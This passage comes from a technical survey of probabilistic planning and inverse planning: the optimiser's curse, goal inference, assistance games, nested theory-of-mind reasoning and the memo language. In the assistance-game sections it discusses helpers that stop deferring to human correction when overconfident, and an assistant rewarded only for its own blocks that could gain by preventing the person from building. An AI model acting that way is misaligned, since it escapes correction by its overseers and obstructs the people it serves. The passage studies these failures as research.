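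The difficulty is finding the right probabilities. Data on breakfast choices are plentiful, but it is hard to say how often a rover should drive to the worse of two rocks, and its operator would presumably never want it to. Tolpin and Dobkin conjecture that maximising reward is right only in rare cases, but such cases seem quite common for machines built to do a job.

### The optimiser's curse

If a planner chooses the policy with the highest estimated value, that estimate is usually too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Suppose every option is worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85 with three options, 1.54 with ten, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the planner picks the highest one, which tends to contain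 a favourable error.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that applies to any set of options. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best option, whose overestimate averages zero.

The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, they originally reported an average disappointment of 0.22, but later corrected it to 0.54 because of an error in their simulation (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

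Planning over several steps can compound the problem. Andrew Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes decision trees that alternate between averaging over chance and choosing the best option, and notes that the natural estimate from samples is biased. Suppose an agent makes five decisions in a row, each among ten worthless actions, and each step adds fresh errors with a standard deviation of 1. The value estimated at the first decision includes the overestimates from all the later ones, so the whole plan appears to be worth 7.7.

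Exact Bayesian inference under a correct prior removes the curse. Suppose the true values of ten options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in their estimates. The highest raw estimate then averages 2.18. Bayes' rule halves every estimate, because half of the variation is error, so the highest estimate now averages 1.09, which is also the average true value of the chosen option. The two match in general because a correct posterior mean is the average true value given the data, and choosing an option using the same data does not change that.

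Ben-Haim objects that this remedy requires somebody to supply the prior. If all ten options are worth 0 but the planner uses a prior in which they vary as before, it halves a top estimate of 1.54 to 0.77, which is still too high.

Sampling reintroduces the curse even if the prior and the model are right, because the planner then compares noisy estimates of the values that an exact engine would compute. Wingate and colleagues keep the policy with the highest value found during the search, and in a noisy world that value would often be partly due to luck. Testing the policy on episodes that weren't used to choose it is a simple remedy for this part of the problem. Van de Meent and colleagues tested each learned policy on 1,000 new simulated episodes.

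New simulations do not help if the model is wrong, because they contain the same errors. Suppose ten routes each take 60 minutes on average, but the model's predictions are off by independent errors of typically 5 minutes. An exact planner picks the route with the lowest prediction, which is about 52 minutes on average. However many journeys are simulated on that route, they will average the predicted time, while the real journey will still take 60 minutes. With 1,000 routes to choose from, the lowest prediction falls to about 44. A more thorough search therefore widens the gap between the predicted and actual times, even though every calculation is correct. Errors that all routes share, such as a clock that runs slow, do not widen it because they don't affect the choice. By contrast, the whole error in the plan to "pick up the nearest cup" lay in one action.

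## Inferring another agent's goals and helping it

In the examples so far, somebody supplied the utilities and the engine returned a policy. Inverse planning starts from the actions and infers the goals behind them. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

The last term comes from a planner. The program draws a goal at random, runs the planner for that goal, and conditions on the planner choosing the observed actions.

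### One ambiguous step

Suppose Ana leaves home for either a café four blocks east or a library two blocks east and two blocks north. An observer considers both equally likely before she sets off, and assumes that she makes softmax choices among the four directions, with an inverse temperature of 1 and a cost of 1 per block. If she were going to the café, she would start east with probability 71%. If she were going to the library, she would start east or north with probability 44% each, because both lie on shortest routes.

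She walks one block east. The step fits either goal, but it raises the probability of the café to 62%, because someone going to the library would often have started north. Then she turns north. Someone going to the café would do that only 10% of the time, so the probability of the library rises to 74%.

If the observer instead assumes an inverse temperature of 3, and so expects Ana to make fewer mistakes, the same two blocks give the library a probability of 99%.

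The usual reference for this method is Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), *Action understanding as inverse planning*, although the same researchers had already inverted a model of rational action in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). They tested whether people reason this way. In one experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. In some mazes, a wall had a gap. If the dot went around the wall anyway, participants rated a goal less likely if the dot could have reached it faster through the gap. The model does the same, because an agent heading for that goal would probably have taken the shortcut.

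The version of the model that best matched people's ratings allowed the agent to change its goal along the way. A model with one fixed goal can explain a detour only as noise. The experiment measured agreement with human judgements, not how often those judgements are right.

### Putting an existing planner inside the program

Computing what an agent would do in every possible state is slow. Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents*, avoid this computation by calling an ordinary path planner from inside the probabilistic program. Their planner, written in C, grows a random tree of reachable points until one of them has a clear line to the goal. It then shortens the path with small random adjustments, repeats this process several times and keeps the shortest path.

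The planner makes thousands of random choices, so nobody can compute the probability that it returns a particular path. Metropolis–Hastings normally needs that number. The solution is to rerun the planner whenever the algorithm proposes a new goal. The planner's unknown probability for each path then appears twice in the acceptance rule, once because the path is part of the model and once because the planner proposed it, and the two cancel. If new goals come from the prior, the algorithm accepts a proposal with a probability equal to the following ratio, or 1 if the ratio is larger:

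P(observed positions | new path) / P(observed positions | old path)

Both terms depend only on the sensor noise, so the engine never has to look inside the planner.

In one example, a drone flies past an enclosure with openings at the top and bottom. The engine infers that the drone's goal is probably outside, since it could have gone straight in through the bottom. When the researchers close the bottom opening and keep the flight path the same, a goal inside becomes fairly probable, because the path is no longer a detour for a drone heading inside.

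Rerunning works badly if the planner makes important hidden choices, such as picking a random waypoint to visit on the way. For that case, the researchers trained a neural network on 10,000 runs of the planner to guess the waypoint from the observed path. The algorithm weights each guess to correct for the network's errors. As long as the network gives every possible waypoint some probability, a bad network slows the algorithm down but does not change the distribution it converges to.

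This kind of correctness is useful because it doesn't require anyone to trust the network, but it doesn't cover the planner. If a bug makes the planner keep too close to walls, the engine will infer goals as if real drones flew that way. The tests on real behaviour were very small. For two people walking among tables, the inferred probability that they had the same destination was 63% early on and 82% later, and the estimates of 30 human judges shifted in the same direction.

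### Agents that plan a little at a time

Softmax choice models mistakes as slips in carrying out a good plan, but people also fail because they didn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that searches for a while, carries out the most promising partial plan and then searches again. The program draws the length of each search at random. With the settings used in most tests, a search covers about 38 states on average.

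One of their worlds is a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. In one run, the agent uses its first key on a door near the blue gem and gets stuck because it needed to collect two other keys. An observer who assumed perfect planning would rule out the blue gem, since an agent with that goal would not have wasted the key. Under the replanning model, a short search could easily lead to this mistake, and the blue gem is the most probable goal.

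The inference algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, is a form of sequential Monte Carlo in which each weighted guess, or particle, combines a goal with a partial plan for reaching it. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm:

1. runs the planner again for any particle whose plan has run out or no longer applies;
2. multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observation under its plan;
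3. copies the heavy particles and drops the light ones if a few have most of the weight.

It can also give a particle a different goal, or replan from the point where the particle's plan diverged from the observations, so that it can recover a goal it dropped too early. Most steps require little computation because an existing plan usually covers the next few actions.

The baselines used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a softmax policy for every goal in advance. The standard version sampled up to 250,000 states at random. An "oracle" version was given the states the agent would visit, information no real observer would have. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions, and its average computing time per action.

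| World | Possible goals | Replanning model | Standard baseline | Oracle baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: carry a passenger | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block Words: stack letters into a word | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection: attack servers | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

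The standard baseline did no better than guessing in the gem and intrusion worlds because its calculation had not converged, so those rows are more a comparison of speed than of theories of behaviour. The oracle doesn't have this problem. It beat the replanning model in all four worlds at this late stage, but the replanning model was ahead in three of them after only a quarter of the actions.

The test data also favoured the new method, because its own replanning model, with the same settings, had generated the imperfect runs. Accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the agents that stacked letters used a cruder estimate of their distance from the goal. For five real people, accuracy was an encouraging 79% on gems and 73% on letters, although the observer in these worlds had a complete list of at most five goals.

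### Why uncertainty might make a helper defer

A helper that has a probability for each goal still has to decide what to do. In an assistance game, a person and a helper share one reward function, but only the person knows the part that represents their goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2014 paper and a 2016 paper that Russell co-wrote. If the helper has a fixed model of how the person acts, the game becomes a POMDP. The goal is part of the hidden state, like the tiger's position in the tiger problem, and the person's actions are noisy evidence of it.

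Russell has argued that such games could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI, because a machine that is unsure what people want can gain by letting them correct it. Suppose a household robot finds a box of old letters. It estimates an 80% chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 5, and a 20% chance that the owner treasures them, in which case throwing them out loses 10. Throwing them out without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. Asking first is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, because the owner will object only if the letters matter. The robot therefore defers to the owner to meet its own objective, without needing a separate rule.

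But the robot gains nothing by asking if it is already certain. If it thinks the owner answers wrongly more than a third of the time, it does better to throw the letters out without asking.

The person also needs a way to communicate their goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how this can fail in a game with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and then the robot each add one more. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot initially gives it only a 20% chance. The person puts a block at the side. A perfect builder who wanted the first shape would always do this, and one who wanted the second would do it half the time, so the robot's belief in the first shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%.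 The robot still thinks the second shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Starting on top would not have helped the person, because that move fits only the second shape.

If the robot starts below one third, the person has no move that leads to the right shape, however rational the robot assumes them to be. The robot stays uncertain but can't be corrected, because the game has no move for asking or waiting. The paper proves that, in games where signalling carries no penalty, this problem disappears if the robot assumes that a near-perfectly rational person chooses moves with the robot's interpretation in mind.

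### Combining words and actions

People can also say what they want, though often ambiguously. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant for requests such as "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. CLIPS models the person as making a joint plan for themselves and the assistant, carrying out their own part and sometimes putting a few of the assistant's steps into words. A language model estimates how probable the wording is for each possible set of steps. CLIPS then conditions on the person's words and actions together.

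An assistant inferring a person's goal must not condition on its own actions in the way it conditions on the person's. If it treated its own standing still as part of the person's plan, it would infer that the person has a goal that needs no help.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a maze with four gems and on 25 in a simulated household. The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the true goal.

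| Method | Maze | Household |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 63% |
| Words only | 55% | 37% |
| Actions only | 31% | 25% |
| GPT-4V | 29% | not tested |
| Human raters | 67% | not tested |

No method could reach 100%, because the evidence in some problems fits several goals. In the maze, reaching the goal took 26% to 68% longer with the other assistants, two of which followed requests literally, than with CLIPS. When a person asked for one red key but needed two, CLIPS fetched both. When a person had put out three plates and asked for forks and knives, it brought three of each.

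GPT-4V is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models. A more important limitation is that the person being helped was simulated and followed a joint plan of the kind CLIPS assumes. The 100 human participants only judged what this person wanted and what the robot should do.

CLIPS also simplifies planning by choosing each action as if it will know the goal for certain straight afterwards. This removes Russell's reason for deferring. With the box of letters, this robot would calculate that waiting one step is worth nearly 4, since it expects to learn the answer without asking. It would therefore never throw the letters out or ask about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that an assistant needs to plan over its future beliefs to ask useful questions.

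*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) models an observer that does weigh the value of information. In its treasure hunt, a player can spend a few points to watch a better-informed player for one step, or spend more to move. The model infers where the other player may be going, simulates what watching would reveal, and watches only if that should save more points than it uses. The tiger agent listens for the same reason. Across the game's levels, the amount the model watched correlated at 0.83 with the amount 206 people watched. People spent 77.4 points per game on average and the model 76.7, while a player that always kept watching spent 86.0.

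### From four gems to 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

CLIPS considers every possible goal, which is feasible for four gems. Laidlaw and colleagues set up an assistance game in the building game Minecraft, where the person has a blueprint of a house and the assistant does not. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier assistance games. Their system, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. It learns to act by running a tree search on these predictions.

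Working with a simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a player broke one or two misplaced ones.

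This behaviour depends on the shared reward. In one variant, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and they warn that such an assistant could gain by preventing the person from building.

AssistanceZero's larger scale comes with weaker guarantees. CLIPS lists every goal, so its belief update is exact for its model. The beliefs in AssistanceZero are the output of a trained network, so no theorem about an inference engine applies to them. Language models now play similar roles. They write candidate programs for the observed agent in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) and estimate the probability of each action in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025).

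### Confident and wrong

All of these methods depend on an assumed link from goals to behaviour. If people's errors are random, misjudging how often they occur mostly makes the observer too confident or too cautious. But Evans and colleagues point out that many human errors are systematic, giving the example of a person who smokes every day and regrets it.

Suppose a cigarette gives pleasure worth 2 now and causes harm worth 3 later, so it is worth −1 overall. The smoker discounts hyperbolically, and at the moment of choice the later harm counts for only a third of its value. The cigarette then seems worth 2 − 1 = 1, and with an inverse temperature of 1 the smoker takes it on 73% of days.

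An observer who knows nothing about discounting tries to infer whether a cigarette is worth 1 or −1 to this person. Each day with a cigarette multiplies the odds in favour of 1 by 2.7, and each day without one divides them by the same number. If the person smokes on 8 days out of 10, the odds reach 403 to 1. After a month at the same rate, they are about 66 million to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. Making the inverse temperature uncertain does not help, because at any positive value a person who smokes on most days looks like someone who wants to.

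Exact inference would produce these same odds. Worse, the false confidence removes the helper's reason to defer. When a helper is deciding whether to buy this person a cigarette, checking first adds only about one 66-millionth of a unit of utility, so the slightest inconvenience of asking outweighs it.

More observations of the same kind cannot solve the problem, because someone who really values a cigarette at 1 and someone who discounts the harm behave identically here. More generally, any pattern of behaviour fits a perfect planner who wants exactly what they got, a perfectly bad planner who wants the opposite, and an agent with no goals who follows a fixed rule. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this argument in 2018. They also showed that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the absurd explanations can be about as simple as the sensible one.

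There is also evidence that the usual assumption fits people badly. Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well various models predict real Minecraft players. A model that approximates softmax choice had a prediction error of 12.2 and another that pursues the reward had an error of 6.9, while the best network trained to imitate players had an error of 1.9. The two reward-seeking models also built houses much faster than people do.

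### Telling goals from mistakes

Evans and colleagues reply that an observer should infer the biases and the preferences together. The unknowns in their model are what the person values and believes, how noisy their choices are, how strongly they discount the future, and whether they foresee their own impatience. This works if the observer sees choices that the possible explanations predict differently. Beth's longer route around the donut shop, for instance, makes no sense for someone who likes donuts best. The observer could also ask the smoker today whether a friend should bring cigarettes next month. Because the pleasure and the harm are then both far away, the harm outweighs the pleasure again, and the smoker would lean towards saying no. The method can find only the biases that somebody has put into the model, so it is a partial solution to the general problem.

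Another reply is to learn how goals lead to actions from people whose goals are already known. Laidlaw and colleagues gave five players a blueprint and recorded how they built from it. Their final model of a person combines imitation of these players with some planning. It predicts people's actions nearly as well as pure imitation does, and it builds at about their speed. But people who follow a blueprint face little temptation. Such data would be much harder to collect on smoking, where the person's real goal is in dispute.

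Instructions provide a different kind of evidence, and they clearly helped CLIPS. Inferring goals from them also requires a model of how people give instructions, since a person can ask for a cigarette as impulsively as they can smoke one.

A helper can also allow for its model of the person being wrong. Suppose the observer of the smoker had given a prior probability of 1% to "would rather not, but gives in on 73% of days", and split the rest equally between the two original hypotheses. A month of smoking rules out the ordinary non-smoker but doesn't distinguish between the other two, so the probability of the reluctant smoker becomes about 2%. Asking before buying is then worth 0.02 instead of one 66-millionth, and it stays worth that much however long the person goes on smoking.

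## Agents that model each other: pursuit games and the memo language

An observer could infer where Ana was walking because she didn't care who was watching. Someone who does care may take a different route, and the observer may expect them to. A program for this situation needs a model of the other agent, which may itself contain a model of the first agent.

### Two friends and two cafés

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman proposed programs of this kind in a 2014 article on reasoning about reasoning. One of their examples is a coordination game inspired by Thomas Schelling's experiments, which Corpora Lab's *Reasoning about Reasoning* retells with two friends, Alice and Bob. They have agreed on a time to meet but not on a café. Suppose there is one café at the harbour and one at the station, and that out of habit each friend would pick the harbour 60% of the time. Their programs call each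 other:

```
alice(depth):
    cafe = harbour (60%) or station (40%)
    if depth > 0:  observe that cafe = bob(depth − 1)
    return cafe

bob(depth):
    cafe = harbour (60%) or station (40%)
    if depth > 0:  observe that cafe = alice(depth − 1)
    return cafe
```

Each call is an inference query of its own, so this is nested inference. To run `alice(2)`, the engine needs the answer to `bob(1)`, which needs `alice(0)`. It is easiest to start from the inside:

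- `alice(0)` follows habit and returns the harbour with probability 60%.
- `bob(1)` keeps only the runs in which his café matches hers. Both pick the harbour with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the station with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so he goes to the harbour with probability 0.36 / 0.52 = 69%.
- `alice(2)` matches her café to that answer. The two products are now 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.415 and 0.4 × 0.31 = 0.123, which gives the harbour 77%.

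Each extra level of reasoning multiplies the odds that Alice goes to the harbour by 1.5, and at depth 10 she goes there 99% of the time. The two friends meet 52% of the time if both follow habit and 65% of the time if both reason to depth 2.

In other games, an extra level of reasoning reverses the answer. *Inference about inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a teacher who has one of two weighted dice and shows a learner one face. Die A lands on green 20% of the time and on blue otherwise. Die B lands on red 10% of the time, green 30% and blue 60%. The teacher shows green. A learner who assumes the teacher rolled the die gives B a probability of 60%. A learner who assumes the teacher picked a helpful face gives B only 42%, because a helpful teacher with die B would often have shown red, which die A never produces. With one more level, the probability of B falls to 36%. The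 chapter cites experiments in which people reasoned like the second learner, but only when they thought the examples came from a helpful teacher.

### A chase through Bremen

In *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs*, Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate (2018) put two such agents on a map of Bremen, Germany. A runner travels between two of ten marked places while trying to stay out of sight. A chaser tries to spot the runner without knowing the runner's start or destination. The runner knows where the chaser is now, perhaps from a police radio, but not where the chaser will go next. The chaser has a 45-degree field of view, which buildings can block.

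The full model contains three agents, one inside the other. The innermost is a naive chaser who heads for a random destination. The runner imagines this naive chaser and gives each possible route a weight of exp(−α × time in view), where α works like an inverse temperature. The real chaser imagines runners of that kind. At every time step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws K possible plans for the chaser from a randomised path planner.
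2. For each plan, it draws L possible routes for the runner and weights them by how well they avoid an imagined naive chaser.
3. It multiplies the weight of each route by exp(α × time the chaser would see the runner) and averages over the L routes.
4. It picks plans in proportion to these averages, keeps only the next move of each and starts again.

Seaman and colleagues compared two chasers and two runners, with 50 runs for each pairing. The table shows how often the chaser spotted the runner.

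| | Runner ignores the chaser | Runner avoids a naive chaser |
|---|---|---|
| Chaser expects a runner who ignores them | 98% | 36% |
| Chaser expects a runner who avoids a naive chaser | 98% | 56% |

The simpler chaser heads for the middle of the map, where most of the shortest routes cross. That works against a runner who takes the shortest route, but the evasive runner goes around the edge. The other chaser expects this and searches the less visible streets. Detections rose from 18 to 28, a difference of about two standard errors, so the extra level probably helps, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. It did no harm against the runner who ignored the chaser.

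The researchers also varied how they divided a fixed budget of 2,048 imagined runners per time step, from 2,048 plans with one runner each to four plans with 512 each. More runners per plan generally made the estimates steadier, but the estimates became less robust with very few plans. This test alone took about four million calls to the path planner.

The third step of the algorithm averages exponentials, so it has the same weakness as the program that chose the gamble. Suppose one street would certainly keep the runner in view for 1.2 minutes. Another would keep the runner in view for two minutes half the time and not at all otherwise, which averages one minute. With α = 1, the algorithm scores the first street at e¹·², or 3.3, and the second at (e² + 1)/2, or 4.2. It picks the second street 56% of the time, even though that street is worse on average.

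### Why nested estimates are biased

The obvious repair is to average the minutes first and then take the exponential. The uncertain street should then score e¹, or 2.7. But the chaser doesn't know the average and has to estimate it from imagined runners. With two runners, the estimate is 0, 1 or 2 minutes, and these errors do not cancel. Overestimating by a minute raises the score from 2.7 to 7.4, while underestimating by a minute lowers it only to 1. The average score is therefore too high:

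| Imagined runners per plan | Average score of the uncertain street | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.19 | 56% |
| 2 | 3.46 | 51% |
| 10 | 2.86 | 46% |
| 100 | 2.73 | 45% |
| No sampling error | 2.72 | 45% |

Drawing more plans does not help. With two runners per plan, a billion plans would still give 51%. In general, an unbiased estimate becomes biased once a program applies a curved function to it, such as an exponential, a logarithm or a reciprocal.

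Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, proved how fast the error shrinks. With N outer samples and M inner samples for each of them, and a smooth function in between, the average squared error is at most about

a/N + b/M²

where a and b depend on the problem. This bound approaches zero only if both N and M grow, and the most efficient choice is to increase N in proportion to M². Ordinary sampling needs 100 times as many samples to cut the typical error to a tenth. With one nested level it takes 1,000 times as many, and each further level adds another factor of ten.

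Existing languages did not follow this rule. Earlier work had generally assumed that the usual convergence proofs also cover nested queries, but *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (Rainforth, 2018) points out that they don't. When a program in the language Anglican draws an answer from an inner query, the engine by default draws two candidates and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. For `bob(1)`, this means drawing two cafés from the 60/40 habit. Both are the harbour 36% of the time. One is the harbour and the other the station 48% of the time, and the engine then picks the harbour with probability 60%. Overall, it picks the harbour 65% of the time, about halfway between the correct 69% and the 60% that Bob would have if he ignored Alice. Running Alice's program more often does not remove this error. In Rainforth's own test, Anglican's output was close to what it would have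 produced by ignoring the evidence in the inner query.

A proof that Anglican's sampler converges on ordinary programs could be entirely correct and still give no assurance about `alice(2)`.

There are several ways around the problem. If an inner query has only a few possible inputs, the engine can keep a separate running estimate for each and reuse it, which restores the ordinary rate of convergence. Small problems like the café game need no sampling. For other cases, Rainforth proposes increasing the number of inner samples as the run goes on, for example to about √n for the nth outer sample. Earlier results stay as they are, so the method is easy to add to a language. It provably converges, and for the same total number of samples its bias is at most about twice that of the standard method. In the test, it corrected Anglican's output. But the textbook *An Introduction to Probabilistic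 Programming* (2018) reported that languages still handled nested models in much the same naive way.

A fixed number of inner samples is enough if the outer program uses an unbiased inner estimate only to multiply a run's weight. The Bremen algorithm does this, so it is valid for any L, but its objective gives too much weight to lucky encounters. A designer who wants the chaser to maximise the average time in view has to accept some bias or use many more inner samples.

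### The memo language

Exact inference removes the sampling error, but a nested program can still describe the wrong situation. If a programmer changes the last line of `alice` to return whether the two friends meet, the answer is 100%, because the engine has deleted all the runs in which they don't. In fact, if Alice goes to the harbour 77% of the time and Bob 69%, they meet 60% of the time. The program doesn't record that Alice controls her own choice but not Bob's.

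In *Theories of Mind as Languages of Thought for Thought about Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum demonstrate this error with a WebPPL program in which a woman who wants to avoid a man always succeeds. They call the error "mind control" and note that even experienced programmers make it. It is closely related to the false sense of control that Levine warned about.

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, present a language called memo that is designed to prevent such errors. Its vocabulary includes `knows`, `wants`, `thinks` and `chooses`, and every choice belongs to a named agent. Here is a version of the café problem in which only Alice thinks about the other person:

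```
alice: thinks[
    bob: chooses(c in Cafes, wpp=habit(c))
]
alice: chooses(c in Cafes, wpp=exp(E[10 if c == bob.c else 0]))
return Pr[alice.c == {HARBOUR}]
```

The abbreviation `wpp` means "with probability proportional to", and `habit` is an ordinary Python function that returns 0.6 for the harbour and 0.4 for the station. `E[...]` averages over whatever Alice doesn't know. Meeting Bob is worth 10 to her, so the harbour is worth 6 on average and the station 4. She therefore goes to the harbour 88% of the time, and they meet 58% of the time.

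If the programmer leaves out the `E[...]`, Alice's choice depends on where Bob actually is, which she doesn't know. memo rejects that program before running it, because an agent can only base its choice on a quantity it knows. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) show that WebPPL accepts a similar program and computes a meeting probability close to 100%.

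A proof about the inference engine would not catch this mistake. But memo cannot detect that Bob's habit has changed, that Alice would rather avoid him, or that Bob is also thinking about Alice, because a program that misses any of these facts still follows memo's rules.

memo is also fast. According to COSMOS Summer School's *memo tutorial sidebar*, an agent's options come from a list, an enumeration or an array. The compiled program can therefore fill a table with all the combinations and add them up, which avoids the bias of nested sampling. Graphics processors can compute many cells of such a table at once. MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds* reports that models can need as little as a third of the code and that some run 3,000 times faster or more. These are best cases from the university where the language was developed, though researchers at nine universities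 now use it.

The tables grow quickly with the number of choices. Six choices with ten options each make a million combinations, and ten choices make ten billion. The Bremen chaser's routes come from a random planner and can go anywhere on the map, so a memo version would first have to reduce them to a manageable list.

### A language as a theory of mind

Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others know, believe and want "theory of mind". In September 2026, Chandra and colleagues proposed, in their second paper on the idea, that a language like memo is itself a formal theory of mind. On this view, the theory is what all programs about particular situations, such as a student looking for a food truck, have in common, and the language's rules specify it by excluding everything that contradicts it. No single program can be the theory, because people reason about endlessly many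 situations with different numbers of people and levels of belief.

One objection, which goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that it is hard to see how the mind could have a separate system for judging what someone is thinking, because almost any fact can matter to that judgment. Chandra and colleagues reply with the example of SQL, a language for searching databases. SQL has no built-in knowledge of flats or bedrooms, but it can search a list of flats once a programmer has described the data. Similarly, their memo program for the student keeps the map and the rules of movement in ordinary Python code, and the memo compiler handles only beliefs and choices.

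The proposal also offers a way to compare theories by changing the language. Without `thinks` and `observes`, memo can represent what an agent knows but not what it falsely believes. The researchers suggest this reduced language as a starting point for describing how three-year-olds understand other people. If they instead remove the rule that agents must know what they base their choices on, the language can describe an omniscient being.

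Memo is a rather weak theory of what people will do. It allows an agent to prefer the worst café or to reason to any depth, so most of the predictions come from the program written for each case. Separating the language from these programs is useful for assurance even if the psychology is wrong. Developers can test the compiler once for all models, but they need to check the map, the preferences and the depth of reasoning for each model.

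### Where the regress stops

Without a limit on depth, `alice` and `bob` would call each other forever. The simplest fix is to set a fixed depth at which one agent acts from habit. *Inference about inference* also describes a listener who, with fixed probabilities, either takes a sentence literally or reasons about why the speaker chose it, so the reasoning stops at a random depth.

A modeller still has to decide how many levels of reasoning to include. This matters little in the café game, where further levels only strengthen the same answer, but in a pursuit game they can keep reversing it. Suppose a runner leaves a park by the north or south gate and out of habit takes the north gate 70% of the time. A chaser who knows this waits at the north gate. A runner who expects that takes the south gate and always escapes. A chaser who expects the runner to do this waits at the south gate, where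 they catch every such runner but only 30% of those who follow habit. A runner who expects the chaser at the south gate goes north again.

The chaser in Bremen who expected a naive runner was in this position and spotted the evasive one only 36% of the time. Seaman and colleagues did not test a runner who reasons one level further and anticipates their best chaser, so the 56% does not measure how that chaser would do against such a runner.

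An agent does best by reasoning one level deeper than the others, not as deeply as possible, and it has to learn their depth from how they behave. In a well-known game, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, they average 50, so the best reply is 33. If they all work that out, the best reply is 22, and repeating this reasoning endlessly leads to 0. But if a group averages 25, the winning number is about 17, and the player who said 0 loses.

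*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) gives a cooperative example in which two agents have to swap opposite corners of a 3 × 3 grid. If neither models the other, both go through the centre, collide and get stuck permanently. If one of them predicts the other's route, it goes around and both arrive. The prediction is right because the other agent isn't predicting its partner's route. If each expected the other to go through the centre, both would take the detour.

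A planner can also treat the other agent's reasoning depth as unknown and infer it, just as an observer infers a goal. If the model only includes depths up to four, it leaves out an opponent who reasons to depth five, and exact inference doesn't fix that. Interactive POMDPs provide a general framework for planning with beliefs about other agents' beliefs. memo can express them, but finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard.

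The chaser in the park can also use a strategy from game theory that doesn't depend on depth of reasoning, which is to choose a gate by tossing a coin. This catches any runner half the time, even one who knows about the coin toss. But most runners may be following habit, and waiting at the north gate would have caught 70% of those.

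## Models written by language models and solved by planners

People wrote nearly all the programs described so far, one situation at a time, which is an old complaint about the approach. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that POMDPs are difficult to use in practice because an accurate model requires careful engineering. They have a language model write the program and a conventional planner solve it. The language model contributes general knowledge, such as that keys open doors, and the planner does the search.

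*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that the finished program runs without the language model, so people can inspect it and reproduce its predictions exactly. The program also runs much faster than the language model. In a small test world in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner looked three moves ahead using a machine-written program that matched the world exactly. It scored 7.5 per episode, the same as with the real rules, and planned each episode in 0.03 seconds. When a language model predicted the result of each move instead, the planner was limited to looking two moves ahead, took 86 seconds and scored 0, while random moves scored 3.8. An unknown part of the planner's failure came from replies that it couldn't read as a game state.

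### Proposing, testing and repairing

Curtis and colleagues call their system POMDP Coder. It starts with a short description of the task, ten demonstrations by a person, and code that fixes the vocabulary. For the tiger problem, the vocabulary consists of two tiger positions, three actions and three things the agent might hear. The language model then writes four short functions in Pyro, which give the starting state, the effects of actions, the observations and the rewards. For each function, the system repeats these steps:

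1. Run the function on the recorded situations and collect the recorded outcomes that it never produces.
2. Compute its coverage, which is the share of recorded outcomes that it can produce.
3. Choose a version to repair, with a preference for high coverage, and show the language model some of its failures.
4. Stop when coverage reaches 100% or after 25 repairs.

The system hides some of the demonstrations from the language model and includes them in the coverage score, so a function that only memorises examples scores badly. The planner then acts, and the system repairs the functions again after each episode.

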